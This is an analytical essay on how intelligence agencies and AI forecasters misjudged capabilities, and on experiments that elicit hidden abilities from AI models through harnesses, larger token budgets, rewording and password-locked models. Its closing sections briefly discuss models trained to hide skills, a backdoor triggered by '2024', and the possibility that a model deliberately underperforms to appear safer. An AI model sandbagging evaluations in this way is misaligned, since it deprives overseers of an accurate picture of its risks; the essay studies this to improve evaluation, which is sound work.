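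According to the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998), assessments based only on what analysts knew lagged behind the actual programmes by two to eight years and missed some important programmes entirely. For example, American analysts expected any country to run a series of test flights before deploying a missile, because the United States and Russia had done so. North Korea deployed its No Dong missile after what was probably a single successful test, and the Commission judged that the American government didn't realise this until long afterwards.

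The Commission wanted analysts to start with what they knew was missing. It advised them to look at what goes into a programme, such as foreign experts and new buildings, as well as what comes out. It also advised them to compare countries, write down rival hypotheses and collect evidence that could disprove them. All of this is sensible advice for someone testing an AI model, who could ask what training the model has had and which tools it will have, as well as counting the tasks it passed.

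The Commission's own forecast shows how such reasoning can go wrong. The Commission concluded that North Korea and Iran could acquire missiles able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. CIA Director George Tenet defended his agency's longer timetable in a letter reported by the Arms Control Association, writing that the available evidence supported it and that outside experts had reviewed it.

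Five years later, Thielmann checked the forecast in *Rumsfeld Reprise*. None of these countries had tested an intercontinental missile, which needs a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, or even a missile with a range of 3,000. Thielmann, a fierce critic of Rumsfeld, called the forecast "spectacularly wrong".

That is too strong, because the five years were to start from a decision that the Commission never claimed to have observed. Thielmann himself allows that the Commission may have misjudged the countries' intentions rather than their speed. North Korea has since tested such missiles, though well after the five years were up. But a forecast that starts from an unobserved decision is very hard to prove wrong, and most readers assumed that the five years had already begun. Similarly, someone who predicts what a model could do "with serious effort" should say how much effort that is.

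The report also seems to have influenced the next official estimate. Thielmann says that in 1999 the intelligence agencies began dating a new missile threat from the first test flight instead of from when the missile was ready for use. They also gave more prominence to what countries could do than to what they were likely to do. Both changes made threats appear closer, even though the missiles had not changed.

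### Missiles and weapons that weren't there

American analysts made the opposite mistake about Soviet missiles around 1960. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first two satellites in the following weeks. According to a CIA (1975) history, analysts soon judged in an official estimate that the missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and was possibly a crash programme. They had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were building. According to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, the press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of missiles ready to launch during the 1960 presidential campaign, and John Kennedy blamed the government for letting a "missile gap" open.

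A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records what the agencies had forecast the year before. The last row of this table gives official estimates from September 1961 and October 1963, after much better information had come in:

| Source of estimate | Missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | Missiles on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
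| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimates (launchers) | 10–25 | 105–120 |

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the source of the range of 10 to 25, attributes the "sharp downward revision" to this new information. The range is still an estimate, not a count from Soviet records, but if it is right, the CIA's earlier figure was six to 15 times the true number, and even the Army and Navy's was at least double it. Averaging the three forecasts would have given 133, so consulting more agencies would not have solved the problem.

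According to the same document, the new information strongly supported the agencies' estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles. Their overestimate of the longer-range ones probably came from inferring what the Soviets had built from what they could build. The 1957 test showed that the missile could fly, but not how many launchers there were.

The failure over Iraq in 2003 was larger. The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. They also found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no mobile factories for making them and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The commission wrote that about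 the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with longer ranges than the United Nations allowed.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, officials underestimated how far Iraq had got with its nuclear programme. According to the Sun Journal, the commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb believed that this experience, together with Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, influenced how officials judged the country afterwards. Silberman said that the agencies had relied on assumptions from 1991, and RFE/RL reported that he also blamed a lack of new information for their later misjudgement.

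The CIA history treats a large gap in information, which better intelligence closed only in late 1961, as central to the missile gap dispute. The dispute is therefore not clear evidence of a reaction to the surprise of 1949. The best evidence that one failure can provoke its opposite is the single case of Iraq, with some support from the changes after the Rumsfeld Commission's report.

Rumsfeld's commission blamed analysts for not going beyond the evidence, and Silberman and Robb's blamed them for not making clear how much of their analysis consisted of assumptions. An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by writing, for example, that a model passed 20% of the hacking tasks, that she expects better tools to raise this to 35%, and that she bases the 35% on one earlier model that improved by about as much. If that earlier model turns out to be unusual, readers will know that the 35% needs revising.

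### What surprising cases can show

Historians remember the Soviet bomb, the missile gap and Iraq because the estimates were badly wrong and a great deal depended on them. Like published jumps in AI scores, these cases were picked for being surprising, so finding two underestimates and two overestimates among them doesn't show whether estimates generally erred in one direction. Bailey's study comes closer to a fair sample, because he selected quantities that had at least five independent measurements, whatever the results were.

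Underestimates are also easier to discover than overestimates. A country with a bomb that analysts missed may test it, and instruments can detect the explosion. The National Security Archive describes how Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pushed for such instruments before 1949, to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". But it took an invasion and a long search to establish that Iraq did not have the weapons that intelligence agencies had described. With AI, a single run can prove that evaluators underestimated a model, while someone who overestimates its hidden ability can always say that nobody has found the right prompt yet. Underestimates will therefore probably be overrepresented among known mistakes.

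Selection is less of a problem for the conclusion that experts' ranges are too narrow, because this was also true of ordinary measurements that nobody picked for being dramatic. The intelligence cases fit the same pattern. The Soviet test came before the supposed earliest date, and the number of Soviet launchers in 1961 was at most half the lowest of three forecasts. An evaluator without better information should make her range wider than feels natural, perhaps twice as wide if AI tests are about as reliable as measurements in medicine or particle physics. AI tests could well be less reliable, since evaluators have had much less time to learn how they fail.

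Whether intelligence estimates were too low or too high depended on what analysts assumed about the part they couldn't see. Analysts of the Soviet bomb estimated too low because they assumed there was no undiscovered uranium, while analysts of Soviet missiles estimated too high because they assumed there were undiscovered launchers. Alfour thinks people usually assume that what they haven't found doesn't exist. These cases show that experts sometimes do, but that experts under pressure to expect the worst can assume the opposite.

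For hidden AI ability, though, the physicists' kind of overconfidence, setting a range too narrow, can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a model passes 40% of a set of tasks, and an evaluator thinks better elicitation would add between 0 and 10 percentage points, with every value equally likely. Her average is 5 points. If the range should have been twice as wide, it would have to run from 0 to 20, because the model has already passed 40% and the gain can't be negative. The average would then be 10 points, so she has underestimated the gap by half without any tendency to favour low numbers. This argument fails if the 40% is itself too high, for example because the model had seen the answers in training.

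## Forecasts of AI capability compared with outcomes

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict how AI models would score on particular tests, and later published the predictions next to the results. They wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, so these records are less selective than a collection of famous intelligence failures. But most of the questions, like Cotra's predictions for 2026, were about models that didn't exist yet, so a forecast that turned out too low doesn't show that people underestimated existing models.

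### Four results that forecasters thought unlikely

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021 with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of difficult high-school contest problems, by June 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%.

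The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a larger exercise. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. This table, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI models went on to achieve:

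| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single row is weak evidence against the forecasters, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but the four rows together are much stronger evidence. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures. But all four depended on the same few companies making progress with the same kind of model. If the least likely result never happened without the other three, the joint chance would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

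The four results reflect the same fast progress, so they are much weaker evidence of bias than four independent results would be. Suppose a well-informed person in 2022 should have given such fast progress a 50% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 10%. Seeing fast progress once favours the 50% forecast over the 10% forecast by 5 to 1. Counting it as four independent results would inflate that ratio to 625 to 1.

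The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants weren't pessimistic about new technology in general. The experts, who had done better than the superforecasters on AI, did worse on both of these questions.

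Some of the error in the AI forecasts probably came from underestimating training budgets. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, the blog predicted that a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect small training budgets will predict modest scores, even if they understand today's models perfectly.

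Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods across the 38 questions: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these methods suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. Extending the trend is therefore a sensible starting point for an evaluator, although it would have been hard to apply to the Mathematical Olympiad, where the outcome was a medal rather than a gradually rising score.

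There are signs that people learn from such surprises. In mid-2022, Steinhardt predicted the MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, giving a probability for each possible range. The results missed his median in opposite directions by unremarkable amounts, with MATH at the 41st percentile of his forecast and MMLU at the 66th. Surveys of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts had more mixed results. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but they underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics. In mid-2022, researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do this within months.

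### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI progress during 2025. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
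| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters may have had smaller increases to predict than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. They still correctly predicted large gains on every test.

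Outside the benchmarks, forecasters underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a current one would have raised the forecast to $19.2 billion at most. Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

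The survey's respondents were far from typical. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. They mostly got the benchmarks right, so not everyone seems to underestimate AI. But they were forecasting only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting about three, so the two records don't show which group was better at forecasting. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

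The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of the panel from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

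This forecast of the best single model's score was much too low, and looks like an error of five years. A reader pointed out under the post, however, that the score came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some model could already solve. Someone who had looked at which problems each model solved would have been less surprised by the jump.

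A more recent forecast concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panellists answering between 20 April and 11 May 2026 were told that the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR must have tested the model before that date, so the 1.5-hour figure was probably out of date when many panellists used it. If so, some of their error came from underestimating current capability rather than later progress.

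Checking forecasts like these partway through the year makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. A record score can't fall, so by May 2026 researchers can already know that a forecast for December was too low, but not that it was too high. Questions about dates have a similar problem. If an AI wins a gold medal years earlier than expected, researchers can score that forecast immediately, but they have to wait years to learn that progress was slower than expected. The tournament still has 134 unresolved questions, and the next group of them doesn't come due until 2030.

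AI may beat superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench earlier than forecasters predicted. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes an earlier wave of the panel, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

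An AI that is indistinguishable from human forecasters has not beaten them, and a test with too few questions can hide a real difference between them. Panellists had also warned that the human benchmark dates from a single exercise in 2024, and that with enough AI entries, one would eventually beat it by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in these objections because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objections are good. The result does not prove that AI now has better judgement than experts.

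Todd (2026) is more confident that people underestimate progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic and that AI experts were also too pessimistic, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He estimates that developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18. He counts his own forecasts from March 2025 among those that were too slow. Todd usefully scores several groups over the same period, but that period is only one stretch of unusually fast progress.

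### A direct test for bias

A better way to look for bias is to check the forecasts for every question in a tournament against the answers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did this for a tournament it had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each of these, Open Philanthropy found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell, as with Steinhardt's predictions. If the forecasts were well calibrated, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If forecasters tended to underestimate progress, too many would be near the top.

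Over all 69 questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread, but errors in opposite directions had offset each other, much as people's estimates for ChatGPT had averaged out to the right figure. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that result was too weak to rule out chance.

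Some of the overestimated quantities have little to do with AI. One was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which researchers mostly use for scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Apart from those questions, the forecasts underestimated benchmark scores, in line with the results from 2021 and 2022. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the analysis is not independent evidence about a different period.

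Like the physicists' error bars, the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, even on questions where the forecasts were too optimistic. On those questions, the true value fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasters had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

### When the model already exists

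A survey about biological weapons comes closest to asking experts what current models could do. It used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work developed with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when an AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030.

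The institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists perform. Based on results from April 2025, they found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top performers. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, treats this as crossing the threshold. The median respondent was therefore wrong by more than five years.

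It is less clear that the respondents were wrong about models that existed when they answered. The institute says that experts are underestimating current capabilities, but also that models reached some of the thresholds in the months after the survey. If o3 was one of those models, the respondents were predicting the near future. Even then, respondents who expected an event in five years when it was only months away had probably misjudged how good the existing models were or how fast they were improving.

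The respondents may also have misjudged the virologists. Nobody had yet measured the teams' performance, so respondents had to estimate both the AI's score and the human experts'. A respondent who estimated the AI's score perfectly could still have put the date much too late by overestimating the best team's score.

The error was serious by the experts' own estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched the top team. An official who believed the threshold was years away and relied on the first number would have used a risk estimate one-fifth of the one the experts thought appropriate.

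Answering questions about laboratory work is easier for an AI model than guiding a beginner through it. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by the nonprofit Active Site in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the AI models available that summer, including some without their biosecurity safeguards.

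While the trial was under way, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted what share of participants would complete all three tasks. Their median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% (five of 76 people) and 5.2% (four of 77). With so few successes, the trial can't exclude a modest benefit from AI, but a 95% confidence interval for the AI group runs from about 1% to 13%, so 27% was much too high. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40% for that group. The superforecasters' median was 16%.

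Some of this error came from misjudging the laboratory work, since the forecasters also expected too much of novices without AI. But they also predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, and it didn't raise it at all. The trial doesn't show what the models could do when used well, because an experienced biologist might have got far more out of them than a beginner could. What beginners can manage with AI is the relevant measure for some threats but not all.

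The difference between test scores and practical help also makes a result from the 2025 survey harder to interpret. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did so. Epoch AI concludes that people underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own models, and the Active Site trial, which measured that help directly, found less than people expected. Later models may be more helpful than those in the trial, so the rating could still be right.

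Experienced programmers also overestimated how much AI would help them with work they knew well. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR's original paper, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while experts in economics and machine learning expected cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even after using the tools in the trial, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

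METR (2026) has since reported data from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to risk being assigned to work without AI.

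The second trial therefore tends to miss the cases in which AI helps most, much as Feiler's deadline hid the workers' fastest times. This doesn't make the original forecasts more accurate, because they were about the tools of early 2025. But an evaluator who used the 19% slowdown to estimate the effect of today's tools would probably underestimate them.

The novices and the developers had to draw out the models' abilities on their own, so their results depend on both the models' abilities and the users' skill. To test whether people underestimate an overhang, researchers would have to record predictions about one model, keep that model unchanged, and then have skilled people try much harder to bring out what it can do.

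## Experiments that try harder to bring out a model's abilities

Researchers often run the second half of that test by comparing a model's scores before and after giving it a better prompt, better software or more computing time. Any difference beyond chance comes from the set-up, so these experiments measure the elicitation gap directly.

A higher score with the second set-up shows that the first missed some of the model's ability, provided that the second didn't do part of the model's work or give it more chances to guess. If the score stays the same, the model may have reached its limit, or the researchers may have tried the wrong thing.

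### Revealing an ability or adding one

Some elicitation methods reveal an ability the model already has, while others add something it didn't have. Which of these a method does depends on who supplies the missing part and on which tools and help the evaluator has agreed to count.

A prompt can reveal a model's ability or add knowledge. In 2022, researchers found that asking a language model to work step by step could greatly improve its answers to arithmetic problems. That request reveals an ability because it contains nothing about the answer. A prompt that names the security flaw in a server adds knowledge, unless the people the evaluator is worried about would know the flaw too.

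Repeated attempts by a model reveal a usable ability if someone can recognise a success. A hacker can tell whether he has got into a server, so a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts may be enough for him. But a patient who receives 20 different diagnoses from a model can't tell which is right, and a doctor who picks the right one is adding her own knowledge.

A harness that keeps a model's own reasoning reveals abilities the model already has. Tools are a mixed case. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a program to find its way through a maze-like game, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions. The code interpreter was an addition, but Astra wrote the programs, so it makes sense to count the result as what Astra can do with an interpreter. A larger computing budget likewise reveals what a model can do at a higher price.

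Fine-tuning is the hardest method to classify, because further training can teach a model something new. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in a prompt. Success after such training would not show that the model already had this ability. The amount of training is a useful clue to whether an ability is new. A few examples can stop a model from refusing requests, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule, but they are unlikely to teach it much chemistry. The distinction matters less once people can download a model, since they can fine-tune it too.

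Researchers have tried to compare the gains from different methods by asking how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research that found gains equivalent to five to twenty times more. These gains are large, but a single range for all methods is little help in estimating the gain on a particular task.

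### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much one lever can hide the effect of another. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness adds features much like the two settings that OpenAI had tried on GPT-5.6 Sol. The widely reported scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but Astra was using its "max" reasoning effort for the first and "high" for the second. ARC Prize also published the scores at matching levels:

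| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

A score that levels off as one setting increases may only show that something else is limiting the model's performance. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort step by step from medium to max adds 16 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. An evaluator who had only that harness could easily conclude that Astra was approaching its limit somewhere above 60%, but with the other harness it scores 96.7% with no reasoning effort.

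Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and the gap didn't come from spending more money. At max effort, the full test cost about $17,300 with the Provider Adapter and $26,100 with the Standard harness. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that the games can't measure how much more it could do.

ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness as the like-for-like score, since the Provider Adapter uses features that a company designed for its own model. Comparing scores from different set-ups can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. So about 37 of the 92 points between the two scores came from changing the set-up.

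### Larger computing budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) varied the computing budget more systematically. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each run could use millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The harness summarised long histories. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it learned whether each one was right.

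The table compares the largest budget that published tests typically use with the budget in this experiment. The last column is a rough way to compare very different increases, and it assumes that every doubling adds the same amount.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
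| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because the experiment used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models.

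AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that larger budgets raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%, more than the table shows, because it starts from a smaller budget. It measures the increase from one million tokens to ten million, while the table starts from 7.3 and 16 million. For the same model and tasks, stopping at one million tokens therefore leaves a large gap between measured and achievable performance, while stopping at 16 million may leave almost none.

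The models also gained more from the larger budget when they were told whether their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. People who ask a model expert-level questions usually have no answer key, so their gain would be closer to 8.3 points. Even that may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was right, whether or not the model could tell which one. A hacker is in a better position because the target's response shows whether an attack worked.

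AISI has found some of the clearest gains in hacking. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At that limit, the average run cost only about $10.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, so a well-funded attacker could use a larger budget than most evaluators can afford to test.

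This is better evidence about evaluators' judgement than most experiments provide, because AISI also describes the assumption behind small budgets. Until late 2025, extra computing time rarely changed the results, since models got stuck early. Small budgets were therefore reasonable until the models changed. The mistake came from relying on an outdated finding about older models, rather than from the tendency to ignore unknowns that Alfour blames.

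A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. AISI had already warned that its estimates with the smaller limit understated what models could do, but readers didn't know that the error was sevenfold.

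Extra computing time also has limits. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were training other models. When the agents tried to raise scores on an easy mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks that required a different strategy from the one the agents started with, more tokens refined their work but didn't lead to better decisions.

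How evaluators divide a budget also matters. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents on open-ended tasks improve quickly at first, but one long run eventually does worse than separate fresh attempts. Human contestants keep improving. An evaluator who sees a long run level off should therefore try starting again before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

The agent that uses the most tokens doesn't always score highest. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench's hacking tasks, but on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. This compares different models, so Opus might still have scored higher with a larger budget.

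### The same question in other words

A model may also fail because of how someone worded the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked 13 models the same questions in several ways, using software to check that every version had the same meaning. The models always gave their most likely answer, so any change came from the wording and not from random variation. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were:

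| Measure | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 38.3% |
| Average over all wordings | 37.4% |
| Most common answer across wordings | 38.4% |
| At least one wording | 49.2% |
| Every wording | 25.0% |

Changing the wording hardly affected the average score, but it changed which questions the model got right. Faghih and colleagues treat the 49.2% as the upper limit of what the model knows, which would mean the original wording understated its knowledge by about 11 points.

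Some of those points could be lucky guesses, but the study argues that luck is very unlikely when answers are open-ended, since someone who knows only that the answer is a city has thousands to choose from. This is a good reply to the objection about blind guessing, and the smallest model's results support it. That model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got only 0.3% of the questions right in at least one wording.

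An informed guess is more likely to be right by chance. Suppose a model knows that an event happened in one of ten years and guesses independently among them each time it is asked. If the question is asked in eight wordings, the model has a 57% chance of being right at least once. Requiring two right answers would lower that chance to 19%. McFadyen and colleagues similarly count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds at it in at least two separate runs.

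Even without lucky guesses, the 49.2% would be hard to use, because picking the right wording requires knowing the answer. Taking the most common answer didn't improve accuracy. Faghih and colleagues also had models rephrase each question themselves before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this lowered GPT-4o from 20.9% to 18.4% but raised GPT-4.1 from 39.4% to 41.8%, a gain of about two points, compared with the 11 points possible with an answer key.

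This result may not extend to other tasks or newer models, because SimpleQA tests recall and most of the 13 models are much older than today's best. Success with one wording out of eight would be much more useful on a task where users can check the result, such as writing a program that has to pass a test.

### Skills that researchers hide on purpose

In all these experiments, nobody knows how much the better set-up still misses. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt and colleagues, describes a method in which researchers train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Other people then try to recover the skill without it.

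Suppose the model solves 60% of a set of problems with the password and 20% without it. If fine-tuning without the password raises the score to 50%, it has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or three-quarters. That fraction is close to a direct measurement of the detection probability, which evaluators usually have to guess.

Such a test supports a claim about ordinary models only if they fail for the same kinds of reasons as the test models. Redwood Research points out that the test models all underperform because researchers designed them to. A natural failure might respond differently to training, although Redwood thinks success with several varied examples would be reassuring. A model could also hold back on its own, perhaps to appear safer than it is.

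The more serious limitation for unknown unknowns is that researchers can only hide skills they have already seen. Recovering a model's known score of 60% doesn't show that the same method would find an unseen ability that would have raised the score to 90%.

### When elicitation sets an upper limit

To use a test as an upper limit on risk, an evaluator has to show that her testers can bring out the model's abilities at least as well as anyone who might misuse it. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors. They may well outnumber lone terrorists and have more skill, so if they can't get the model to do something, it's reasonable to assume that lone terrorists can't either. The contractors can't match everyone who works on open-source models, but they can keep up with the methods those people publish, as long as the model stays on secure servers.

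Fine-tuning could provide a stronger upper limit on a model's abilities, but only if training corrects the model's underperformance. Redwood gives an example with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training does not penalize the underperformance. The evaluator may then mistake the poor result for a lack of ability.

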